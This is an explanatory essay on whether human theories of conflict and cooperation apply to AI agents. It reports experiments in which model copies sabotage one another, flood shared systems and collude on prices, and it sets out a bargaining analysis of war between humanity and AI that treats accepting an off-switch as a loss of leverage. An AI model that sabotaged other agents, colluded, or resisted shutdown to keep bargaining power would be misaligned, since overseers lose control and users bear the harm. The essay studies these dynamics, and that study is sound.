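# Whether theories of human conflict and cooperation apply to artificial agents

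## Human conflict theories, artificial agents and what transfer means

Theories of human conflict and cooperation try to explain why people and groups fight, why they favour their own side and how they make peace. They come mostly from psychologists, economists and political scientists. An artificial agent is software that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal without a human directing every step. As companies deploy more of these agents in the same codebases and markets, researchers have begun to ask whether these theories also hold for software.

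Suppose two agents are at work on one program. Each has instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and neither knows about the other. Each finds its work overwritten, restores it, and after a few rounds starts shutting down whatever keeps undoing it. Anyone who reads the logs will want to call this a rivalry. If the agents had teammates whom they spared, the word might be loyalty, and if one agent went on blocking the other after the job had ended, it might be a grudge. Something close to this has happened. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one language model were in much this position and soon began sabotaging one another. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

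Words like "grudge" describe the logs well enough, and they also explain the agent's behaviour if they let an observer predict what it will do when conditions change. A person with a grudge treats the offender worse than a stranger, keeps doing so when there is nothing left to gain, and may stop after an apology. An observer can check for each of these in an agent, for example by hiding the record of past obstruction or swapping in a newcomer who has obstructed nobody. If the agent kills any process that touches its files, no matter whose process it is, then it is following a rule about files and "grudge" doesn't explain its behaviour. The human theories are useful here because they include causal claims that observers can test in this way.

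The subject here is the psychology of conflict between persons and between groups, with some help from political science and game theory. In sociology, "social conflict theory" usually means something else: a tradition that runs from Karl Marx, who explained history through class struggle, to writers such as Lewis Coser, who argued in the 1950s that conflict can help hold a society together.

### Robbers Cave

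Realistic conflict theory traces hostility between groups to competition for things that both want but cannot both have. Its best-known test is a summer camp that the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) explain in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that they chose ordinary boys who were healthy, middle-class and doing fine at school, came from stable families in the same city, and did not know one another. This meant that religion, troubled childhoods or old grudges could not explain any hostility that developed between them.

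During the first stage, the staff kept two groups of boys apart and gave each group tasks that needed joint effort. Leaders emerged, and the boys came to regard certain places as "ours". They punished breaches of group custom with ridicule, silence, threats and occasionally force. In the second stage, the groups, by now the Eagles and the Rattlers, met in contests that only one could win. Insults followed, then hostile acts (the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag), and each side came to think badly of the other. In one test, the boys picked up beans against the clock, then looked at projected images and estimated how many each boy had collected. Sherif and colleagues note that every image showed 35 beans. The boys still tended to credit their own side with more and the other side with fewer.

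Sherif and colleagues found that solidarity within each group peaked when hostility between the groups did. They concluded that teaching cooperation within groups is not enough to improve relations between them. Likewise, training agents to be good teammates may not improve how they treat other groups.

In the third stage, which was the main purpose of the experiment, the staff first tried contact alone. They brought the groups together seven times, for activities such as meals, a film and firecrackers, and let them interact freely. The seventh meeting turned into a fight with bread rolls and mashed potato. The staff then tried what Sherif called superordinate goals, or shared goals, which rival groups both have and can reach only together. They shut the valve on the camp's water tank, put boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tap. Thirsty boys from both groups worked at the tap for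 over half an hour, taking turns and offering each other knives and advice, then drifted off to catch lizards together. The groups were throwing food at each other again that evening.

The next episode involved a film that neither group could easily afford alone. Each group agreed to pay $3.50, which came to 31 cents for each of the 11 Rattlers and 39 cents for each of the 9 Eagles. The boys accepted this as fair because they were thinking in terms of groups. Then there was a staged breakdown of a truck that was supposed to fetch lunch, with the tug-of-war rope from the tournament lying nearby. The hostility faded only over a series of such episodes, and Sherif and colleagues were clear that one or two would not have been enough.

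Some of the hostility at Robbers Cave may have come from the staff. It was the last of three camps, which Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* dates to 1949, 1953 and 1954, and the psychologist Gina Perry has interviewed people who were at them. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that staff inflated scores to sharpen the rivalry, supplied the matches for flag burning and let the name-calling continue. O. J. Harvey, who organised the 1954 camp, told Perry that they deliberately let the Eagles win because they feared the group would fall apart and want to go home. The 1953 camp had failed. Winners there congratulated losers (their counsellor called them "soft"), one boy found a staff notebook full of observations, and both teams turned their resentment on the adults. Perry also cites the psychologist Michael Billig, who pointed out in 1976 that each experiment had a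 third group, the staff.

Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, goes further and argues that the researchers orchestrated the hostility and then presented it as spontaneous. He places the staged destruction of property at Robbers Cave, but the incident in Perry's article, in which staff pulled down a tent and hoped that one group would blame the other, happened at the 1953 camp. In *Nick Haslam reviews 'The Lost Boys'*, a review of Perry's later book, Haslam grants that the team's provocations inflamed the contests, but he finds her verdict a little ungenerous. He thinks it reasonable to study on a small scale how animosity starts and how people relieve it.

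Competition produced hostility at Robbers Cave with adult help, but a year earlier competition with adult help had not been enough. The study is therefore poor evidence that competition alone causes hostility. Sherif and colleagues made a slightly weaker claim, that the way groups' goals fit together sets the limits within which leadership, norms and solidarity also matter. There is better evidence that shared goals reduce hostility. According to *Promoting prosocial behavior in an unequal world*, later research has confirmed that shared goals can bridge a divide between groups, though a large gap in resources may stop the groups from adopting them.

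### Favouritism without a contest

Sherif's boys were competing in a tournament. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at Bristol, asked how little it takes for people to favour their own side, and found that it takes very little. In his method, the minimal-group experiment, researchers sort participants into meaningless groups and measure whether they favour their own. The first participants were 64 schoolboys aged fourteen and fifteen, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. Each boy estimated numbers of dots, and the experimenters then told him which group he was in, seemingly based on his estimates but actually at random. He then divided rewards between one member of his own group and one of the other, without knowing who they were and without gaining anything himself.

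Suppose participants choose how to divide points between a boy in their own group and a boy in the other group. The options range from 19 points for their own group's boy and 25 for the other, down to 7 and 1. The first option gives both boys more points, but the last puts their own group's boy 6 points ahead. According to *Educating to Tolerance*, participants mainly chose the largest difference in favour of their own group, regardless of the totals. Tajfel published the finding in 1970 in the Scientific American article *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, and concluded that merely dividing people into groups is apparently enough to trigger discrimination.

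Social identity theory grew out of this. It claims that people sort themselves and others into categories, that these categories become part of how they see and value themselves, and that they therefore want their own group to compare well with others. Favouring the group, on this account, protects self-esteem. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in the main statement of the theory, granted that open conflict of the kind Sherif arranged is often enough to make people act as group members, but denied that it is necessary.

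*Exploring the Motivation Behind Discrimination and Stigmatization Related to COVID-19* presents the two theories as opposed on this point, since one holds that discrimination requires conflict and the other that the mere existence of groups is enough. But favouring one's own group is different from harming another. In *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, grouping people by letters of the alphabet was enough to produce favouritism. Yet 57 of 79 people with one letter, and 70 of 87 with the other, treated the out-group no worse than they treated people who belonged to no group. Worse treatment seemed to require an actual rivalry. If that holds up, each theory may be right about one of these two behaviours.

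The minimal-group experiments have critics too. Lönnqvist has found no evidence of misconduct, but he objects that the experiments remove everything people normally use to divide things fairly, such as merit and need. He also argues that participants probably realise they are in an experiment and play along. Psychologists also disagree about why people favour their own group in these experiments, and this disagreement becomes important when the participants are language models.

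### Goals, spirals and blame

Morton Deutsch, an American social psychologist, based his 1949 theory of cooperation and competition on goals rather than groups. In the theory, a situation is cooperative when one person can reach a goal only if the others reach theirs, and competitive when one can reach it only if the others fail. He claimed that people in cooperative situations accept each other's work in place of their own, take advice and come to like one another, while people in competitive situations duplicate effort, distrust what they hear and get in each other's way. He tested this on psychology students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in groups of five. In some groups, all five would get the same grade, which depended on how the group did against other groups; in the rest, the members competed with each other for grades. The students who shared a grade divided up the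 work more, listened better and were friendlier.

Deutsch later added what he called a crude law, that the effects of cooperation tend to bring about more cooperation, and the effects of competition more competition. For example, competition gives people grounds for suspicion, which leads them to compete more.

Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's textbook *Social Conflict* (1986) describes what happens once that loop is running. It treats escalation as a set of changes that tend to occur together. Tactics get heavier, more issues and people become involved, and each side's aim shifts from doing well to winning, and then to hurting the opponent. One of the book's causal models is a spiral, in which each party responds to the last injury by injuring the other. In another, more worrying model, a long enough conflict changes the parties' attitudes, their leaders and their sense of what the group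 is for, and these changes can keep the fight going after the original issue has gone.

Conflict escalates faster when each side assumes the other means harm. Hostile attribution is the habit of reading another's harmful or obstructive act as intended when it may not be. In the classic demonstration, published by the psychologist Kenneth Dodge in 1980, schoolboys learned that an unseen boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on, either out of clear malice, with clear good intentions or for no clear reason. Aggressive boys and their peers reacted similarly when the intention was clear, but when it was unclear, the aggressive boys reacted as though it had been malicious. Sherif and colleagues describe much the same reaction among the Eagles. On the morning they found their burned flag, they also accused the Rattlers of putting ice in the swimming hole, because the water felt cold to one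 of them, and of throwing rocks into it, because another had stubbed his toes.

All of this involves feeling, which some researchers think is essential to conflict. In *Conflict Inside Out*, Campos, Martinho and Paiva (2013) set out to build human conflict theory into virtual characters for a game that teaches children to settle quarrels. In their model, two parties with different goals are in conflict only if the difference also involves emotion. If that is right, either software agents need something like emotion to have conflicts, or what they have only looks like conflict from outside. This is less of a problem for Deutsch's theory, where the main cause is how goals fit together, because goals can clash without emotion.

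### Why anyone cooperates

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Agents can easily end up in one. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, where an agent could presumably improve its own chances by asking more often. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with automatic requests, as many as thirty a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

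People escape such traps fairly often, and the usual explanations are reciprocity (I help those who help me), reputation (others hear how I behaved), punishment (I suffer if I cheat) and norms (shared rules about what one does). At Robbers Cave, the boys had norms and punishments within each group in a matter of days. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) covers a broader class of problem, in which people, organisations or machines could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. One of its examples is a driver who blocks the road while waiting for a parking space. The driver would happily let the cars behind pass if they could convincingly promise not to take the space. Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to explain some wars in a similar way. In this model, fighting harms both sides, so they fight only when something prevents an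 agreement both prefer.

### Two kinds of agent

Which of these explanations could apply to a piece of software depends partly on how it acquired its behaviour. A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring actions more likely next time. Such an agent can be trained without any human text. If two agents trained this way start to fight over a resource, the cause must lie somewhere in the rewards, the environment and the learning method, rather than in imitation of people.

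A language-model agent makes its decisions using a model trained on large amounts of text, most of it written by people. That text includes peace treaties, football forums, accounts of feuds and quite possibly Sherif's book. When such an agent favours its own team, it may be responding to its current incentives or repeating a pattern from that text, and its behaviour can look the same in both cases. Developers also commonly train language models further with rewards, so the behaviour could come from the text, the reward training or both.

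### Pattern, cause and remedy

The claim that a theory of human conflict or cooperation transfers to artificial agents can mean three things. The pattern may transfer, so that agents behave as the theory predicts people will. The cause may transfer, so that agents behave this way for the reason the theory gives. Or the remedy may transfer, so that whatever solves the problem among people also solves it among agents. Anyone who sees the pattern in agents and goes straight to the remedy is usually assuming that the cause transfers too.

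Theories of human conflict seem to transfer poorly to artificial agents in one experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard social dilemma of game theory. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher score whatever the other does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. Anthropic had agents play the game repeatedly, with the chance to talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which wrecked their scores.

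Cooperation among people in repeated games often breaks down too. The usual explanation is that somebody cheats, the others notice and lose trust, and they start cheating in turn. But players who all defect at once are not reacting to a defection. Anthropic attributes the result to the tendency of copies of one model to make similar choices in similar circumstances, even when the range of possible choices is huge. In another of its experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The payoffs may still have contributed. Perhaps every copy spotted the same profitable moment to defect, in which case part of the cause is the same as in people. But Anthropic's explanation does not involve a loss of trust, which is what a mediator would look for among people.

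The remedy then fails too. Among people, one might publicize each player's record, so that a player who defects today finds no partners tomorrow. That works on someone who keeps the same identity from one game to the next and would be worse off with a bad reputation. Anthropic observes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose. A designer could give them one, but the designer would then be supplying the condition the remedy needs, and every copy might still misjudge the same situation. Mixing in agents that run on different models or have different information might help more, though nobody would prescribe that for a loss of trust among people.

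Views on whether theories of human conflict and cooperation apply to artificial agents differ roughly by what people think causes the behaviour these theories describe. Some think the theories apply because people and programs with incompatible goals face the same incentives. Others think they apply because agents acquire human social behaviour, either from the text they learn from or from designers who build it in. Sceptics think the theories do not apply because agents lack what the theories assume, such as a lasting identity, emotions or a reputation to protect.

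## The case that conflict theories about incentives apply to any agent

Two petrol stations on the same road can cut prices until neither makes any money, even while their owners stay good friends. What each owner stood to gain by undercutting the other, and whether either could have trusted the other to stop, explain the price war better than their feelings do. Some people argue similarly that theories of conflict apply to artificial agents because the incentives are the same. If a theory explains fighting entirely by the situation, they reason, it should hold for anything in that situation, whether a person, a state or a program.

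Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, gives the main statement of this view in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He looks for the causes of war in the parties' relative power and incentives rather than in their leaders' character, partly because nobody can say much now about the motives of whoever will be in charge. He also assumes that both sides mostly act rationally. This makes his conclusion more worrying, because if war can break out between parties who make no mistakes, better judgement alone won't prevent it. The artificial side might be one very capable system, a swarm of identical agents or an alliance of different ones, but he thinks these differences "will matter less than the structures of the game they are playing".

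Goldstein takes his theory from political science, above all from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is destructive, both sides would do better to agree on its eventual outcome at the start and skip the fighting. Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational and leaders who let others suffer the harm, and asks why two sensible parties who know how destructive war is might still fight.

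### A deal that beats fighting

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 from the fighting itself. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any split that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any split that gives A less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting.

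If A's chance of winning is p, and fighting would cost A and B c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both sides would accept any split that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the total cost of fighting. A stronger A can demand a larger share, but its strength gives it no reason to fight.

Fearon argues that the absence of a world government, a popular explanation for war, is insufficient. It explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose to when war harms both sides. Competition, which realistic conflict theory treats as the cause of hostility, is not a sufficient explanation either. In the bargaining model, competition only gives the parties something to bargain over, and a theory of war still has to explain why the bargaining fails.

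One possible reason is that the prize won't divide. The three copies that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment had this problem, since none could have finished its rewrite with a third of a program. Fearon thinks this is less of an obstacle than it looks, because parties can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. (Mafia dons, he notes, have apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery.)

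*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) generalizes this argument. A lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than a war with the same odds. A peaceful alternative therefore exists even when the prize can't be divided. But the loser of the lottery has to accept the result, and may still be able to fight.

### How the deal fails

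Now suppose the parties disagree about the odds. A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is 0.5. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and demands at least that. B expects 50 − 10 = 40, so it will concede at most 60, and no split satisfies both. Their estimates differ by 0.3, which is worth 30 points of the prize, but they would save only 20 between them by not fighting. No deal is possible whenever the disagreement is worth more than the parties would together save by not fighting.

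Fearon doesn't think this is a full explanation. Two perfectly rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ because the problem is hard and they reason about it differently, the cause is a limit on their reasoning. If their estimates differ because each has secrets, they could both gain by sharing them, so something must be stopping them.

His answer is that each side also wants a good deal. If B can get a better offer by claiming to be tough, it will do so whether or not the claim is true, so A will ignore it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they had expected bluster. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances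 at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because revealing the plan would have made it less effective.

A deal can also fail when both sides have all the relevant information. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and fighting would lose each of them 10. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 tomorrow, and no agreement they make today will bind A tomorrow. If B fights now, it can expect 40 − 10 = 30. If it waits, A will be able to get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves B with at most 20, so B fights now. Both would do better if A could promise B a permanent share of 35, but A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong. A could give B the whole prize today, but if they will be dividing similar prizes for years, that doesn't make up for B's smaller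 shares later.

Powell's general rule is that when the parties care enough about the future, they fight if the shift in power is larger than what peace would save. Here the shift is worth 30 and peace saves 20. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.75, B could still hope for as much as 35 later, and the parties could make a deal. Fearon points out that the declining side in this situation attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects an attack.

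A similar problem arises when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.5 if B does. A can expect 75 − 10 = 65 from attacking, and B can expect 50 − 10 = 40, so B won't accept a split that gives A more than 60. Both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war that they start at the same moment, but at least one will always be tempted to break the deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat can't help them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. Fearon doubts that this problem explains many wars by itself and thinks it mostly makes the other problems worse.

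These steps use what the parties want, what they would lose by fighting, how likely each is to win, what each knows and whether promises are binding. None of them involves anger, identity or biology. In Fearon's example, two people "(or states)" divide $100, and the numbers are the same for either. States don't have bodies or feelings, though their leaders do. Powell reports that the same rule about shifts in power covers coups, civil wars and politicians who tie up a policy in bureaucracy so that their opponents can't undo it. If the rule applies to juntas and legislatures, it is hard to see why it wouldn't apply to a program that has goals and can estimate its odds.

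### What happens when one side is artificial

Goldstein argues that these problems would be severe in a conflict between humanity and advanced AI. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. There are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and weapons that work on people may not work on software. AI systems also learn their strategies in training rather than following a designer's plans, so even their makers may not know what they would do.

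Both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds, so Goldstein adds reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may weigh evidence differently from people. Many people think of AI as a docile tool and may treat their own victory as certain. Each side also has reasons to bluff. Only the incentive to bluff is a cause of war by Fearon's strict standard. The other two reasons concern how the parties think, which somewhat weakens Goldstein's claim that the players matter less than the game.

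His argument about power shifts fits the theory better. AI systems may gain strength steadily as developers use more data and computing power, suddenly when a new ability appears, or faster and faster if the systems improve themselves. People would then be in B's position in the example, facing an opponent whose odds are about to rise. Some disputes would be about power itself. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who agreed to let it improve itself.

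Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon to argue that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than continuous ones. Powell describes that work as being about power that shifts because one side makes a concession, such as giving up a mountain pass. It therefore supports Goldstein's point about the off-switch more directly than his point about systems that grow stronger regardless of what anyone concedes. Powell also found that a small jump in power may not be enough to make fighting certain. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, one side's chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points.

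Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how far a war goes once it has started. Suppose each side can fight a limited war or a total one. If both hold back, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

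People often coordinate without communicating by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are options that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to choose them. Asked to name the same positive number without talking, people tend to say 1. In war, a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as a focal point for limiting the fighting. But such limits work best when they mean something to both sides. A country can spare its enemy's cities and hope that its own will be spared in return. An AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Even tit for tat becomes difficult when neither side can tell what would count as responding in kind.

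Goldstein suggests trying to supply what is missing by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing "price lists" that match each human city to a cluster of computers.

Missing focal points seem the least secure of his three causes. Discussing a game of the same form, Fearon found it far-fetched that a few parties who all want the better outcome would fail to reach it, since they could talk. The argument also depends heavily on what kind of thing the players are. Two software agents on one server both have files, processes and a share of the computing power, so a rule such as "neither of us touches the other's directory" means the same to each of them. Missing focal points may therefore be more of a problem between people and agents than among agents.

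### Agents with no human psychology

Researchers put simple programs into conflicts long before language-model agents existed. If hostility or favouritism appears among programs that have no feelings and were not trained on text, then it doesn't require human psychology.

In *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod simulated agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent had one of four tags and two inherited rules. One rule determined whether it helped neighbours with its own tag, and the other whether it helped neighbours with different tags. Each round, an agent started with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowered the helper's chance by one percentage point and raised the neighbour's by three. Offspring appeared on an empty square next to the parent and inherited its tag and rules, with occasional mutations. Each agent also had a 10% chance of dying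 each round. Over 2,000 rounds, agents that helped only their own tag grew to about three quarters of the population, compared with the quarter expected if rules were random.

The agents' favouritism closely resembles the favouritism in Tajfel's experiments. Social identity theory attributes this pattern to people protecting their self-esteem, but the agents had no self-esteem to protect. This supports the incentive view, and it also means that favouritism among agents is not enough to show that they identify with their group.

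Later work made the result look narrower. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from the model and found that more cooperation evolved without them. Small changes in where offspring could appear also altered the findings considerably. Bausch concluded that frequent contact with close relatives produces the favouritism. In re-runs of the original model, about nine in ten neighbours with the same tag were relatives, so an agent that helped its own tag was mostly helping its family. When agents met at random, only 23% favoured their own tag and 61% helped nobody. Software agents at work don't usually have offspring nearby, so they may not develop favouritism this way.

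Whitaker, Colombo and Rand modelled cooperation based on reputation, rather than geography as Hammond and Axelrod had. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018), simulated agents decided whether to donate to one another, partly on the basis of the other's reputation. Each agent had a level of prejudice against outsiders, which also marked the group it belonged to. Agents copied the strategies of more successful agents. Over thousands of runs, cooperation and prejudice grew together, and agents cooperated mainly with insiders. Prejudice spread less easily when agents dealt with outsiders and learned from them, and when the population contained more subgroups. The agents needed very little intelligence to copy successful strategies, and nobody had to program them to dislike strangers.

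*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, describes an experiment with two agents that learned from experience. They moved around a small map and collected apples worth one point each. Either agent could also fire a beam, which earned no points but temporarily removed the other agent from the game after two hits. The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed away. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to fire often when apples were scarce, because removing the other agent left more apples to collect. Each agent learned as though the other were part of the environment, so it was very unlikely to be attributing hostile intentions to the other.

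In another of their games, two agents hunted prey and earned more if both were nearby at the capture. Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, which let them learn more complicated behaviour. These agents were more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the hunting game. A difference in how aggressive agents are by nature would not easily explain both results.

A related experiment shows that aggression can have very different effects in different games. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-pool Resource Appropriation* (2017), Julien Perolat and colleagues used a game in which apples grew back only if other apples were left nearby. The agents first learned to pick every apple, but later they learned to use the beam to keep rivals away, and the apples recovered.

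The apple games support Sherif's idea that scarcity leads to hostility, without camp staff inflating the scores. They are weaker evidence for the bargaining model because the agents could not make each other offers, so nobody can tell whether they would have preferred a deal.

### What the argument assumes

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. He thinks the model is no longer interesting if the two sides don't have roughly equal power. People don't bargain with ants when they step on an anthill, because they lose almost nothing by fighting.

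The simulated agents didn't meet these conditions. Hammond and Axelrod's agents couldn't anticipate anything, and their behaviour came to fit the incentives because agents that did badly left fewer offspring. Leibo's agents repeated whatever had earned them apples. A typical language-model agent doesn't change in either of these ways while it works. For its behaviour to fit a new situation, it has to reason about the payoffs there, or developers must already have rewarded it in similar situations. An agent that developers rewarded in a different game may keep a habit that earned rewards in that game. Its behaviour would then have come from incentives, but an observer couldn't predict it from the incentives the agent faces now.

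The arithmetic also requires each side to have a lowest acceptable offer and stick to it. Language-model agents may not, since rewording can change their choices. Suppose A accepts 55 when the split is described as a gain but refuses anything below 75 when it is described as a loss, and B will concede up to 70. Whether they fight then depends on the description, even though the odds, costs and prize are the same.

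A defender of the incentive view can reply that states aren't consistent either, since governments change and cabinets disagree. Powell models one such case, a divided state, as a game in its own right, in which the faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning helps it stay in power. Someone could model an agent with conflicting instructions in the same way. The defender can add that developers want agents that finish their tasks, and will keep training away inconsistency that gets in the way. This reply is sensible but partly a prediction. If it is right, the bargaining model should fit agents better as they become more capable, which researchers can check. However, an agent could become very reliable at finishing tasks and still be erratic about what share of a prize it will accept.

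*War Is in the Error Term*, which builds on Fearon's article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly chance. This is a problem for historians, who have only one July 1914 to study. Researchers who work with software agents can run the same dispute a thousand times, vary the odds and the costs, and count how often fighting breaks out. If the bargaining model holds for these agents, fights should become much more common once one side's lowest demand exceeds the other's highest concession.

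Researchers could also test what causes the fighting. In some runs, they could show each agent exactly what the other can do. In others, they could make promises binding, for example by letting each agent inspect a program that will carry out the other's side of the deal. If only the shared information stops the fighting, the agents disagreed about the odds. If only the binding promises stop it, they had a deal that one of them couldn't be trusted to keep. The difference matters most in long conflicts. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well, yet keep fighting. If agents do the same after many rounds, giving them more information about each other is unlikely to help.

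## The case that agents acquire human social behaviour from training or design

The bargaining model does not assume that agents have human traits. Other researchers, by contrast, think social psychology applies to artificial agents because people have given them human behaviour through training or design.

Agents can acquire human social behaviour from training data or from deliberate design. Language models learn to continue text, and in much of that text people take sides, retaliate, defer to experts and go along with the majority. To continue such text well, a model must pick up some regularities in how people behave, such as that an angry reply often follows an insult. When a developer then sets the model to work alongside other agents, it may keep producing what a person in that position would plausibly do. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026)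 calls what models bring with them from training "implicit social priors". By contrast, the designer of a reinforcement-learning agent decides what earns a reward, and can deliberately include a human motive such as envy in the reward formula.

This view and the incentive view often predict the same behaviour. If sellers can earn more by colluding to keep prices high, they will probably do so, whether they reason about payoffs or copy people. The predictions differ when the payoffs give no reason for a behaviour. For example, the incentive view gives no reason to expect an agent to side with a majority when it gains nothing by agreeing. An agent that learned from people should still side with the majority in roughly the situations where people do, and a change in wording alone should be able to change its choice.

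### Social theory as a starting assumption

Ng, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026), in *Social Theory Should Be a Structural Prior for Agentic AI*, argue that anyone who models a system of interacting agents should build social theory into the model from the start. Engineers often treat agents as interchangeable and independent, with behaviour that stays the same over time. Ng and colleagues would instead assume that agents follow different strategies, that each depends on the agents around it, that agents and their connections change each other, and that the population's behaviour keeps shifting even when nothing outside it changes.

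*Social theory should be a structural prior for agentic AI* draws on mathematical models of how opinions spread, according to a summary of the paper. In one of these, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their contacts' opinions and their own initial opinion. Suppose an agent starts out 20% confident in a claim, its contacts are all 80% confident, and it gives the two equal weight. Its confidence rises to 50% and stays there as long as its contacts don't change their opinions. The calculation works equally well for people and programs, provided someone can measure the weights. Ng and colleagues' framework therefore requires only that agents influence one another roughly as the equations describe, not that they have human motives. Training on human text is one reason to expect such influence, though not the only one.

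The same summary describes a test on MoltBook, a forum for AI agents, with about 2.1 million posts and 39,700 agents. Between 31 January and 8 February 2026, well-connected agents gained and lost the forum's points in a different pattern from agents at the edge of the network, and the distribution of points changed from day to day. This is good evidence against treating agents as independent and identical, but weak evidence that they behave like people, because almost any network with some popular members would show the same differences, and scores on a new forum are bound to change. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), another analysis of MoltBook, raises the question of whether such structures grow out of the agents' interactions or come from central promotion and outside coordination.

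*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) compares agents with people, using a year of activity on Chirper.ai, a social media site run on language models. The data cover 7 million posts and 32,000 agents. Like people, the agents tended to connect with similar agents and influenced one another. But their toxic posting followed a different structural pattern from people's, which suggests that they had not absorbed human social behaviour wholesale.

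### Majorities and experts

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (also titled *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*), Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into 15 scenarios and ran each several times. The scenarios included competition for shared resources, work passed from one agent to the next, and group decisions. Nobody told the agents to conform or collude.

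In one scenario, seven agents checked a news story quickly through popular outlets, three checked it more slowly through specialist sources, and another summarized the evidence and gave a verdict. The story was false but popular. After five rounds, the summarizer called it true in six of ten runs. In another scenario, a moderator had to choose between two fixes for a faulty phone. It initially favoured a software patch, which was the correct fix. After hearing three engineers argue for the patch and seven analysts argue for slowing the processor, it switched to the wrong fix in all four runs.

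Neither agent had any obvious reward for agreeing with the majority, so this looks like the human-like conformity that the acquisition view predicts. But following a majority is often sensible. When Huang and colleagues made the engineers the majority and started the moderator on the wrong fix, the moderator switched to the right one in three of four runs. In the other case, it gave too much weight to seven agents who all relied on the same sort of customer reviews. An agent with no human habits could make the same mistake if it counted their opinions as seven separate pieces of evidence.

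The result for deference was clearer. Five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines supported, and the third, instructed to act as a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a worse one. The last two, an auditor and a summarizer, then settled the plan. They chose the right treatment in all ten runs when their instructions didn't mention the clinician's standing, but the wrong one in all ten when their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, even though they were also warned that authorities can be wrong.

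People also defer to seniority, which is why airlines train crews to speak up. But the agents may just have been following instructions, since an operator who mentions that a colleague is highly experienced presumably wants that to count. Copies of one model also tend to act alike, so ten identical outcomes are weaker evidence than ten people making the same mistake would be.

Huang and colleagues also had three agents sell identical goods over ten rounds, with each sale going to the lowest-priced seller. They counted a run as collusive if prices climbed or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the instructions also recommended valuing long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents were also given a patient, reward-seeking persona. The payoffs were the same in every version, so if the persona caused the difference, payoffs alone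 can't explain it. But with only five runs of each version, the difference could easily be chance. In similar games at Anthropic, sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and sellers without one used public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Either view can explain this collusion, since colluding is profitable.

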